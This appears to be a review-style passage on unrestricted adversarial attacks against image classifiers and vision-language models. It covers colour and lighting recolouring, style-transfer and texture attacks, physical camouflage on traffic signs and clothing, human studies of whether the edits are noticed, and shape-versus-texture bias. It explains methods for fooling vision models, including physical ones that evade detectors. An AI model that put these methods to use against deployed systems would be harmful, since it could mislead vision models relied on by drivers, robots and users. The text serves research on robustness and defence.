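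JPEG compression raised VGG-19's error rate on images recoloured by NCF from 57.7% to 62.6%. It raised the error rate on clean photographs by a similar amount, from 11.4% to 17.4%, so the increase does not show that compression makes NCF stronger.

Converting the images to greyscale separates the attacks more clearly. It should remove nearly all of the changes made by cAdv and ColorFool, which leave lightness unchanged. After conversion, cAdv's images caused only 1.1 percentage points more errors than clean photographs. ColorFool's caused 4.4 points more, perhaps because a screen cannot show some of its extreme colours and clipping them changes their lightness. NCF changes lightness as well as colour, and its images still caused 11.2 points more errors.

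Even so, converting images to greyscale was a poor defence against cAdv. It raised VGG-19's error rate on cAdv's images from 23.4% to 27.8%, because the network had been trained on colour images and did worse on all greyscale ones. Conversion did help against NCF, reducing the error rate from 57.7% to 37.9%.

### The blue road

In an unrestricted version of cAdv, Bhattad and colleagues gave the colourisation network no hints and let the search change the network's weights. This turned a grey road blue in a picture of a car, and a classifier labelled the picture a tench even though the car was still plainly visible.

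Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned to associate blue with photographs of fish in the sea, just as it seemed to associate green with golf carts. This is evidence for a spurious feature, in this case a colour that is common in a class's training images but does not determine whether an object belongs to that class.

The evidence for this explanation is still thin. Tench live in lakes and slow rivers, so the sea is an unlikely background for them. The search also tinted the whole picture, not only the road. Painting only the road a plain, even blue would test the explanation directly. If the classifier still labelled the image "car", the original error must have depended on something else in the altered picture. Bhattad and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis and leave it for later work.

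They also found that every version of cAdv, including the realistic ones, can create patches that differ from their surroundings in colour but not in lightness, because cAdv keeps lightness fixed. In natural photographs, most colour edges are also lightness edges, so such patches may be absent from a classifier's training data. Some of cAdv's success may therefore come from these unfamiliar patches rather than from the usual colours of the target class. In the street scene, a car that turned blue could fool a classifier for either reason.

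### Coloured light and vision-language models

Bhattad and colleagues also used cAdv against a network that writes captions. In one example, recolouring changed "stop sign" in the caption to "cat sitting". In a harder test, they changed only the second word, to "dog", and kept the rest of the caption. They ran the same tests with tAdv, their texture attack.

Recent attacks on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, often change the lighting instead of the objects. Coloured light is another source of believable colours, because people see it alter whole scenes every day. In *Light as Deception* (2025), ChatGPT picks a suitable colour and direction for the light, and a relighting model produces the new picture. The attack then adjusts the light to cause an error while keeping the picture natural. ChatGPT's general knowledge thus partly replaces the colour library used in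 NCF.

*When Lighting Deceives* (2025) measures the damage from simulated lighting on questions about everyday photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original lighting | Random lighting | Lighting chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 |
| BLIP-2 | 54 | 51 | 33 |

Random lighting caused two thirds of LLaVA-1.6's total loss, so the model was sensitive even to lighting that wasn't designed to fool it. BLIP-2 lost little under random lighting but 21 points under adversarial lighting. Testing only random changes would have made BLIP-2 look much more robust than it was.

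Attackers can also use real lamps. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) applies the approach to physical scenes. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attack models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They warn that making such a model robust to lighting can make it insensitive to colour. This would be a serious fault in a robot told to pick up the red block, though a classifier that only has to recognise a car can often ignore the car's colour.

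Unusual colours cause errors even without an attack. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) includes questions about the colours of abnormally coloured objects, and most models answered only about 30% of them correctly. The paper attributes the errors mainly to expectations about an object's colour, or to connecting a colour with the wrong object, rather than to a failure to detect the colour. If so, a model may recognise a recoloured object correctly but report its usual colour, an error with no close parallel in the attacks above.

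Larger models tend to be more robust to recolouring. In Liang and colleagues' tests, total model size had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the share of images for which a model answered correctly in every colour version. The size of the image-processing component had a weaker correlation, 0.56, although this component was of similar size in most of the models. Removing colour improved most models' answers about camouflaged objects and colour illusions, where the original colours are misleading.

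The colour of printed words can matter too. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) shows models the same sentences in different colours and asks whether each is positive, neutral or negative. It scores these answers as +1, 0 and −1, and measures a colour's bias as its average score minus the average for black text. The words stay the same, so any consistent difference comes from their appearance.

Newer transfer attacks on image classifiers often produce the whole altered picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *IDATA* (2026) is an example. Like the earlier colour attacks, it drops Lp limits on the grounds that small pixel changes fit the substitute model too closely to work well on other models.

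Methods for measuring whether a colour suits its object have also improved. *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker* (2026) describes an attack with the opposite aim to cAdv's, which adds small changes to a greyscale picture so that colourisation networks give it implausible colours. This protects the picture from unwanted colouring. Earlier protections tried to keep the output grey, but often left a faintly blue sky and faintly green plants that still looked natural, so the new attack uses a score for how well colours match a picture's content. Such a score could also limit a recolouring attack, and it is meant to measure the mismatch that NIMA missed in ColorFool's images.

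## Whether people notice the colour changes

cAdv, ColorFool and NCF were all designed to use colours that people would accept. In 2019, Bhattad and colleagues reported that people struggled to tell cAdv's images from real photographs. In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues found that people easily recognised images from cAdv, NCF and the hue-shift attack as modified.

### Choosing the realistic image

Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 online workers an original image and an attacked image for three seconds and asked which was realistic. They used 200 attacked images per attack, made against an ordinary ResNet-50. Guessing would lead workers to choose the attacked image 50% of the time, and they chose it 47.6% of the time for cAdv and 43.3% for the texture attack, tAdv.

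Suppose workers spot the edit and choose the original in a share $d$ of trials, and guess in the rest. They will then choose the attacked image in $(1-d)/2$ of all trials. On this assumption, workers spotted the edit in about 5% of trials for cAdv and 13% for tAdv.

Both figures come from the most favourable settings. The cAdv images had hints in all eight colour groups, which kept them close to their original colours. The other three versions of cAdv scored between 42.7% and 47.3%, and tAdv scored as low as 40.6% in its other settings.

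The study also compared colour changes with pixel noise. Workers chose images from the noise attacks C&W and BIM about half the time. When Bhattad and colleagues let BIM change pixels by up to 0.347 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, workers chose its images only 33.2% of the time. The usual version of cAdv changed pixels by up to 0.448 on average, yet workers chose its images 47.3% of the time. This is good evidence that smooth colour changes are much harder to notice than noise of a similar maximum size.

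This result is weaker evidence that people could not see cAdv's changes. Workers chose BIM's images of mergansers, a kind of duck, 75% of the time and its images of photocopiers only 27% of the time, although BIM's changes were barely visible. This gap suggests that workers often chose the subject they preferred, so many pairs probably showed two different subjects. The study also used 600 pairs, whereas pairing each of 200 attacked images with its original would give only 200. Choices based on the subject would pull every score towards 50% and hide some of the edits that people noticed.

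The method came from earlier work, including *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced StAdv. In that study, 93 people saw each pair of images for two seconds and chose StAdv's image as more realistic 47% of the time. In the small side-by-side test in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, people had no time limit and were asked about slight distortions. They said StAdv's images were distorted in about half of their answers. This suggests that an attack can do well when people choose the more realistic image and badly when they look for distortion.

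Researchers still use the choice test. *SemanticAdv* applies it to edited portraits. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), which describes an attack on product-recommendation systems, treats a score close to 50% as a sign that users cannot tell the images apart.

### Rating one image at a time

Fazlija and colleagues recruited 346 people for their study, SCOOTER, with a separate group for each of six attacks. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked images on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The images appeared one at a time, without the original for comparison, and people spent about six to eight seconds on each.

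Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. The instructions told them what kinds of change to look for, listing photo filters, greyscale and unnatural colouring, and warned that indoor lighting can make a real photograph look yellow.

### Why the study tests for equivalence

A small study can miss a large difference between the average ratings of real and attacked images, so finding no statistically significant difference does not show that an edit goes unnoticed. Suppose attacked images score 0.4 points lower than real ones, with a standard error of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.2 to 1.0, so the difference is not significant, even though the true gap could be a whole point.

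Fazlija and colleagues reversed the burden of proof. They started from the assumption that the gap is too large to ignore and asked whether the data could rule this out. If $\Delta$ is the average rating of real images minus that of attacked images, they tested two hypotheses:

$$H_{01}: \Delta < -0.2, \qquad H_{02}: \Delta > 0.2.$$

The images count as equivalent only if the data reject both hypotheses. A study with a gap of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.05 would pass, because its 90% confidence interval, the relevant one for two tests at the 5% level, runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. The same gap would be statistically significant in an ordinary test. Both results would be correct, since people would have noticed a difference, but a very small one.

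Fazlija and colleagues derived the margin of 0.2 from the data for the three colour attacks. For each attack, they simulated 50 million groups of 50 participants and calculated each group's average rating of the real photographs. In the hue-shift data, these averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, around an overall average of 0.92. A difference of up to 0.2 could therefore depend on who happened to take part.

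### Results on a robust model

All six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 4/255, and any wrong label counted as a success. The model had labelled all 2,966 original photographs correctly, so the success rates count only errors caused by the attacks. People rated only images that had fooled the model.

| Attack | Success rate | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
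|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

No attack passed the equivalence test. Failing it does not by itself prove that people noticed the edits, but even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin.

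NCF fooled the robust model almost every time, so training against small pixel changes gave little protection against it. The hue shift succeeded much less often than on CIFAR-10, where it made an L∞-trained model mislabel about 90% of the images that the model had classified correctly. The choice of photographs probably explains part of this difference. Fazlija and colleagues kept about three per class, favouring those that the model classified correctly with the most confidence, and these should be the hardest to attack. The success rates for the hue shift and cAdv may therefore be lower than on typical photographs.

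DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA alter pictures with a diffusion model. DiffAttack often left textures too smooth, AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds, and ACA produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. The hue shift, the simplest of the six attacks, got a higher average rating than every other attack except AdvPP, although Fazlija and colleagues had expected all three diffusion attacks to look more convincing than the colour attacks.

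The ratings of real photographs also varied between the six groups, although all of them saw photographs from the same collection. The average was 1.03 in the NCF group and 0.59 in the AdvPP group. People apparently trusted real photographs less when the attacked ones were harder to spot. The gap between the ratings of real and attacked images is therefore more informative than the rating of the attacked images alone.

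### Noticing an edit and recognising the object

Bhattad and colleagues asked people which image looked realistic, and Fazlija and colleagues asked how modified an image looked. Neither study asked people to name the object in the picture. A person can be certain that a photograph of a lizard has been tinted red and still recognise the lizard. NCF's low ratings therefore show that its edits are easy to notice, but not that people would get the label wrong.

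Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as successful only if people would still give the image the same label, but they did not test this on the edited images. Their transfer results offer some indirect evidence that people would. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.3% of the hue-shift images that had fooled the robust model, 74.5% of those from cAdv and 65.6% of those from NCF, so most of these images evidently still contained enough information to identify the object.

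For ACA, the figure was only 26.6%, even though people rated its images as less modified than those from cAdv or NCF. An image can look fairly real but no longer clearly show the original object. Measuring how often this happened would require asking people to label the images.

### Why the two studies may disagree

cAdv probably has to make larger edits to fool a robust model, because the attack continues until the classifier gives a wrong label. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that cAdv's colour patches were more prominent in their images than in the original paper. They suggest that the robust model may be responsible, or that the original paper showed unusually good examples.

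In a viewing test of ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and colleagues found that larger colour changes were more visible. They tested three limits on the size of the change, using images made against models trained to resist the attack.

| Limit on colour change | Attack success rate | Pairs judged different |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 14% |
| 0.06 | 30.8% | 42% |
| 0.12 | 71.1% | 75% |

A stronger colour attack was also much easier to see. At the smallest limit, ReColorAdv was about as visible as a pixel attack with an L∞ limit of 4/255, whose images people called different from the originals 11% of the time. But the pixel attack succeeded three times as often against a model trained to resist it.

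The robust model is a less convincing explanation for NCF's low rating. NCF uses the same colour library and number of steps whichever model it attacks, so its images might look almost as modified if it attacked an ordinary network.

The tasks also differed. People in the later study had no original beside the image, which should make an edit harder to spot. But they had more time, had practised finding modifications, and saw 50 images from the same attack, enough to learn its typical look. They also answered a different question. A photograph with a warm filter can look realistic, but participants were told to rate filtered images as modified.

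Bhattad and colleagues randomly chose photographs that their model classified correctly from ten classes, without selecting for high confidence. The photographs in the later study probably needed larger changes for this reason too. To measure how much of the disagreement comes from the robust model, researchers could use SCOOTER's photographs to make cAdv images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and have people rate them on the five-point scale.

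### Automated quality scores

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the six attacks on eight automated measures of image quality and similarity, giving five points for first place and none for last. NCF came first with 31 points out of 40, although people had given its images the lowest average rating. AdvPP, which people rated highest, came fifth with 17.

Seven of the eight measures use features from a neural network to compare a whole collection of attacked images with a collection of real ones. They can miss an odd colour in a single picture if the collections are similar overall. Having more images may also have helped NCF's scores. It had about 2,700 successful images, compared with about 420 for the hue shift, and one of the measures, the Fréchet distance, tends to give worse scores to smaller collections. An attack could therefore appear to produce better images partly because it succeeded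 more often.

Measures that compare each attacked image with its original did only slightly better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, including LPIPS. TOPIQ agreed best with people's ratings overall, with rank correlations of 0.46 for the hue shift, 0.13 for NCF and −0.06 for cAdv.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and human judgments, but they compared averages for whole attacks at different strengths. Predicting which images from a single attack will look modified is harder, so LPIPS may be useful for setting an attack's strength but unreliable for individual images.

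Fazlija and colleagues did not test ColorFool, so the evidence that its images look natural is still mainly the NIMA scores in *ColorFool*.

The vision-language model GPT-4o came closer to human judgments of the colour attacks. Using the same scale and similar instructions, it gave average ratings of −0.91 for the hue shift, −1.41 for cAdv and −1.50 for NCF. It rated AdvPP's images 0.50, so it missed many edits that people noticed. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with 50 people.

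## Transferring texture from another image

An attacker can also change the fine patterns on an object's surface, such as fur, wood grain or rust, using patterns from a second photograph. To do this, a program needs a numerical description of texture that it can compare between pictures of quite different things.

### Texture as a Gram matrix

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, found such a description inside VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained to recognise objects. Each layer of a convolutional network applies many small filters at every position in the image. One filter might respond to orange areas and another to vertical lines. The responses of one filter across the whole image form a feature map. For every pair of filters $i$ and $j$ in a layer, Gatys and colleagues calculated

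$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk},$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. The table of all these sums is called a Gram matrix. An entry is large if both filters respond strongly in the same places.

The table below shows three images with four positions each. In image A, orange and vertical lines occur together, as on a tiger. Image B has the same patches in different places. Image C has as much orange and as many lines as image A, but in separate positions, like an orange wall beside a fence.

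| Image | Orange filter | Line filter | $G_{11}$ | $G_{12}$ | $G_{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

A and B have the same Gram matrix because the sum ignores the order of the positions. C differs only in $G_{12}$, which records how the two filters respond together. For a layer with $N$ filters and $M$ positions, Gatys and colleagues measured the difference in texture between two images as

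$$E = \frac{1}{4N^2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(G_{ij}-\hat{G}_{ij}\big)^2 .$$

This gives 0 for A and B, and $(8^2+8^2)/256 = 0.5$ for A and C.

A Gram matrix describes an image as an unordered collection of patches. *Scheduled Style Injection* (2026) cites a proof that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to reducing a standard statistical distance between two such collections. Natural Color Fool similarly matches the averages and covariances of a picture's colours, but it uses three colour values per pixel instead of hundreds of learned features.

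To synthesise a texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of the original. Matching only the first layer produced little more than noise. Matching all layers up to the fourth pooling stage, about 852,000 numbers, produced textures almost indistinguishable from the natural originals, although the method sometimes failed on very regular patterns such as brick walls. Researchers still use the procedure, and *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes the resulting images as losing their spatial layout while keeping the texture that people notice.

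In deep layers, this kind of "texture" includes much more than a surface pattern. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Gram matrices from VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct ImageNet label was among its top five predictions 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Copying the Gram matrices of a leopard photograph could therefore transfer eyes and ears as well as fur.

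### How tAdv adds the texture

Bhattad and colleagues developed the texture attack tAdv alongside their colour attack, cAdv. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a car "leopard". tAdv first selects the car photograph's nearest neighbour, the most similar image, from a set of leopard photographs. Taking texture from a similar image should require less change to the car photograph.

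tAdv then compares the two pictures using cross-layer Gram matrices, which multiply feature maps from two different layers:

$$G^{m,n}_{ij} = \sum_p f^m_{i,p}\,\tilde{f}^n_{j,p}$$

Deeper layers have smaller feature maps, so $\tilde{f}^n$ is the map from layer $n$ enlarged to the size of the map from layer $m$. An ordinary Gram matrix records which features occur together at one scale. The cross-layer version also records which fine details occur within which larger patterns, such as short hairs within a dark spot.

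The attack changes the car photograph $x'$ to reduce two losses:

$$\min_{x'} \; \alpha\, L_{\text{texture}}(x', x_t) + \beta\, J(F(x'), t)$$

The first term is the difference in cross-layer Gram matrices between $x'$ and the leopard photograph $x_t$. The second term, which has a small weight $\beta$, is a classification loss that falls as the classifier $F$ becomes more confident in the target label $t$.

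Neither term limits how much a pixel may change. The attack relies on early stopping to keep the image plausible, ending the search before the new texture dominates the picture. How natural the image looks therefore depends on the attacker's settings, and people noticed tAdv's edits somewhat more often than cAdv's.

### Strong on the attacked network, weak on others

In white-box tests, tAdv produced the chosen wrong label for 98% to 100% of photographs, all of which the models had labelled correctly before the attack. But when Bhattad and colleagues made images using an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on an adversarially trained ResNet-152, only 2.1% to 6.9% caused an error, depending on tAdv's settings. The rate was 1.38% for both C&W, a pixel attack, and BIM, while every version of cAdv had a higher rate than tAdv.

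The low figures for tAdv come from a transfer test, so they do not show that the adversarially trained network would withstand the attack if the attacker could use its gradients. Part of the drop may also be due to the change of network instead of the adversarial training.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, found the same pattern in an independent comparison. On the network tAdv was built for, it was stronger than Natural Color Fool and the hue-shift attack, but on other networks it was weaker than both. Yuan and colleagues also think colour attacks generally look more natural than texture attacks, because a change to a whole group of pixels is harder to notice.

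### Whether the texture causes the errors

tAdv's high white-box success rate is weak evidence that a leopard's texture makes a network see a leopard. The attack can change every pixel separately, and the classification loss tells it which changes favour the target label. An ordinary pixel attack needs nothing more. C&W uses no texture at all, yet it succeeded on every photograph in Zhao and colleagues' tests. tAdv's changes are also high-frequency, which means that they vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. Fur has this property, but so does adversarial noise.

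If texture causes the errors, the texture loss alone should produce many of them, and a texture from the target class should work better than an unrelated one. An attack that uses only the classification loss, with the same number of steps, should do worse, at least on networks other than the one it was built for. Its success on the attacked network would be weak evidence either way, since pixel attacks succeed there almost every time.

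When Bhattad and colleagues switched off the classification loss, the attack produced the target label for 25% of photographs with a texture weight of $\alpha = 250$. Picking at random from ImageNet's 999 wrong labels would give the target label about 0.1% of the time, so the texture loss clearly pushes the network towards the target. But the full attack succeeds at least 98% of the time, which suggests that most of its successes depend on the classification loss.

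Their table also gives success rates for other texture weights without the classification loss. These figures are identical to those in the next row, which includes the classification loss, so they are probably a copying error. They cannot show whether a heavier texture loss would be enough by itself.

When Bhattad and colleagues took textures from random images instead of the nearest neighbour in the target class, the attack succeeded 99.67% of the time. A classifier can therefore be made to label a car as a leopard using a texture that has nothing to do with leopards. This suggests that the borrowed texture is not the main cause of the error, and that the classification loss adds its own signal to whatever texture is available.

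Even the 25% may overstate the effect of visible texture. The texture loss depends on a neural network's features, which an attacker can change a great deal with pixel changes that people barely see. An image might therefore match a leopard's Gram matrices without looking furry. Researchers could check this by asking people whether they can see the new texture, or by measuring it with an older description of texture, such as the one Portilla and Simoncelli built from hand-designed filters.

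Networks may still rely heavily on texture when they classify ordinary photographs, but other experiments test that more directly.

### Adversarial Camouflage

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) used style transfer to disguise attacks on real objects. A camera often fails to capture small pixel changes, so an attack on a printed object needs large ones. Their method, AdvCam, makes them look like something that might be there anyway, such as rust on a traffic sign or a logo on a shirt.

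The attacker chooses a region to alter and a second image to supply the style. AdvCam then minimises

$$L = L_s + L_c + L_m + \lambda L_{adv}.$$

The style loss $L_s$ compares the Gram matrices of the altered picture and the style image. The content loss $L_c$ compares the altered picture with the original position by position in deeper layers, which helps preserve features such as the lettering on a sign. The smoothness loss $L_m$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Duan and colleagues treat the content and smoothness losses as optional because they sometimes make little visible difference.

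For a chosen wrong label $t$ and a correct label $y$, the adversarial loss is

$$L_{adv} = \log p_y(x') - \log p_t(x'),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives each label. If the network gives the correct label 0.90 and the target 0.01, the loss is about 4.5. Swapping the two probabilities brings it down to −4.5. Duan and colleagues raised the weight $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 10,000 in steps of 1,000 until the attack worked. AdvCam has no limit on pixel changes, so its plausibility constraint is resemblance to the chosen style.

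For physical attacks, AdvCam also simulates changes that printing and photographing may cause. It rotates and resizes the altered object, shifts its colours to imitate different lighting, and places it on random backgrounds. It then optimises the version with the highest adversarial loss, which is the worst case for the attack. This should help the pattern work from more than one position.

### Digital and physical results

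In the digital tests, Duan and colleagues built images on one VGG-19 network and used them to attack a separately trained VGG-19, which is easier than attacking a network with a different design. They used 150 photographs from five classes and gave each class a target label, such as "water jug" for backpacks. AdvCam succeeded on 122 photographs, or 81%. PGD, a standard pixel attack, succeeded on 132 with an L∞ limit of 16/255. An adversarial patch, which is a conspicuous pattern pasted onto the object, succeeded on 101. Duan and colleagues do not say whether the network labelled all 150 photographs correctly before the attack, but this matters little because the network would rarely have given a photograph its target label by mistake.

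In this test, AdvCam took the style from another photograph of the object's own class. It repainted a backpack in the style of a second backpack, and the network classified the result as a water jug. A backpack's style cannot explain that misclassification. In AdvCam, the adversarial loss causes the error, and the style makes the change look acceptable.

In a separate test on 2,000 photographs with random styles and locations, enlarging the altered region from 40 by 40 pixels to 120 by 120 raised the success rate by up to 40%, and a larger $\lambda$ raised it by up to 20%.

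Duan and colleagues then asked 130 people whether single images from the 150-photograph test looked "natural and realistic". Participants said yes for 80.7% of AdvCam's images, 77.3% of PGD's and 19.0% of the patch images. AdvCam's images clearly looked more natural than the patch images, but the gap between AdvCam and PGD could easily be due to chance, since their scores each have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The study left out images on which the attacks had failed. It also showed participants only altered images, so there is no score for real photographs to compare with 80.7%.

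For the physical tests, Duan and colleagues printed each pattern on paper, placed it in a real scene and took 20 photographs with a phone from different angles and distances. A piece of false tree bark made the network classify the scene as a street sign. A cartoon logo made it classify a jersey as an "Irish terrier", while PGD failed in the same scene even with changes of up to 128/255. Stains in three styles made it classify a street sign as a "barbershop". They present these successes as examples without giving the share of photographs that the network misclassified, so it is unclear how reliably the printed patterns work.

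Some of the digital examples change only the background. Flowers behind a spaniel led the network to classify the image as "bearskin", and posters on a wall behind a minivan led it to classify the image as "traffic light". The original label almost certainly still applies in these cases. The paper leaves defences to future work.

### Learning what damage looks like

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, object that style transfer often produces artificial colours and textures because it applies one set of style statistics to a whole picture. For their attack, AdvWT, they trained an image generator, StarGAN v2, on photographs of clean and damaged traffic signs to turn a clean sign into a damaged one. A list of numbers called a style code controls the dirt, fading, cracks and peeling paint.

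The generator applies the code through adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN, which adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each feature map. *Style Transfer* (2025), a survey, describes losses based on AdaIN as an alternative to Gram matrices that requires less computation. For a layer with 512 filters, a Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while AdaIN uses 1,024 numbers. However, AdaIN does not record which features occur together. In the example above, images A and C have the same mean and standard deviation for both filters, so these statistics do not distinguish the tiger from the wall and fence.

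AdvWT starts from a realistic damage code $s$ and searches for a nearby code that lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The altered sign is

$$x_{adv} = G(x,\; s + \alpha|s|),$$

where $G$ is now the generator and $\alpha$ sets how far each number in the code moves relative to its size. Unlike tAdv, AdvWT cannot adjust each pixel separately, because every change has to pass through a generator trained to draw damage. An error is therefore more likely to come from the visible damage, though a generator can also produce fine patterns that affect only a network.

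Irshad and colleagues report that AdvWT fooled classifiers on two sets of traffic signs, in both digital and physical tests, and that training on its images helped a model recognise signs with real damage. They present wear and tear as something that happens without an attacker, but AdvWT's success rate does not indicate how often a rusty sign would be misread on the road, because AdvWT selects damage that causes errors and weather does not.

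### Textures from diffusion models

Many recent attacks change texture with a diffusion model instead of matching Gram matrices. Jiang and colleagues class DiffPGD as a texture attack, for example, although it first adds an Lp-bounded pixel change and then redraws the image with a diffusion model. Because the first step is already a pixel attack, DiffPGD raises the same uncertainty as tAdv.

Jiang and colleagues' own attack, APA, changes the latent code, the compressed code from which a diffusion model draws an image. Small changes to this code can alter what the picture shows, so APA first fine-tunes a small add-on to the model to reproduce the original photograph faithfully, then changes the code to fool a substitute classifier. When both steps were done together, the attack could raise its success rate by making the picture less like the original. Jiang and colleagues report that APA transfers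 better than earlier attacks to both ordinary and defended networks.

*NatADiff* (2025) relies less on the substitute classifier, because its diffusion model adds features that do not depend on any one classifier. Its images transferred to other classifiers far better than those from PGD, Natural Color Fool and DiffAttack, but its success rate on the attacked network itself was only comparable to that of other leading methods. This pattern is the reverse of tAdv's, and is to be expected if NatADiff adds features that many networks associate with the wrong class. Those features may be parts of objects or backgrounds rather than textures.

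### Textures against robust detectors

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested texture attacks on an L∞-trained object detector, a model that finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them. The attackers knew about the defence and could plan for it. The table gives the detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones.

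| Images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Clean | 96.0 |
| Two small pixel attacks | 93.3 and 94.4 |
| Two patch attacks | 55.5 and 9.6 |
| Two texture attacks | 29.1 and 39.6 |

Training against small pixel changes protected the detector almost completely from them but left it vulnerable to large surface patterns. One patch attack did even more damage than the textures, so the weakness is not specific to texture.

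The same paper used recordings of people wearing clothes with two adversarial patterns, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. *AdvTiles* (2026) explains that AdvTexture repeats a pattern so that it works from many viewpoints, while AdvCaT moves the borders between patches of colour until they form a natural-looking camouflage. An optimiser designs both patterns, so neither copies its texture from another photograph. The clothes had been made to fool an undefended detector. A detector with adversarial training alone found nearly everyone wearing them, and adding the paper's spectral defence raised the score to 100%. As with tAdv, patterns built for one network were much less effective against another. The robust detector's low scores came from textures made specifically to defeat it.

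## Whether reliance on texture explains the attacks

Most of tAdv's successes do not depend on texture from the target class, but the colour and texture attacks could still have a common cause. If classifiers recognise objects mainly by their surfaces and people mainly by their shapes, an edit that changes the surface but keeps the outline should fool only the classifier. Much of the evidence for this idea comes from one experiment, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

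### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which the shape comes from one object and the texture from another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 broad categories such as "bear", "bottle" and "truck". Four networks trained on ImageNet classified all of these photographs correctly. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur, while many of the man-made "textures" showed the same object repeated, such as rows of bottles.

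A style-transfer program repainted the objects using Gram matrices from the texture photographs. The researchers made five pictures for each of the 256 pairs of shape and texture categories, 1,280 in all. They left 80 out of the scoring because their shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions did not favour shape or texture. The four networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers converted the networks' ImageNet labels to the 16 categories.

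Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. In a control test that used silhouettes filled with texture instead, people still preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

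### Answers that match neither cue

The formula excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models on the 1,200 scored pictures with multiple-choice questions. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages for two of the models.

| Model | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
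|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 640 | 227 | 333 | 640 / 867 = 73.8% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 732 | 340 | 128 | 732 / 1,072 = 68.3% |

InstructBLIP has the higher shape bias, although it identified the shape 92 fewer times. Its score is higher because it also gave fewer texture answers, and the score excludes its 333 other answers.

Measured shape bias also depends on which labels are allowed. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When the networks could give any ImageNet label, their answers matched the shape in 4% of pictures on average, the texture in 21%, and neither in the remaining three quarters. When the researchers counted only the benchmark's own categories, the shape and texture figures rose to 20% and 30%. These averages imply a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and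 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and pictures.

Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. People's answers agreed at 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. People may therefore have chosen texture so rarely in the original experiment partly because many of the textures were hard to recognise.

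### Training on stylised images

To test whether networks could learn to use shape instead, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps most of the objects' shapes, but its textures no longer help predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet.

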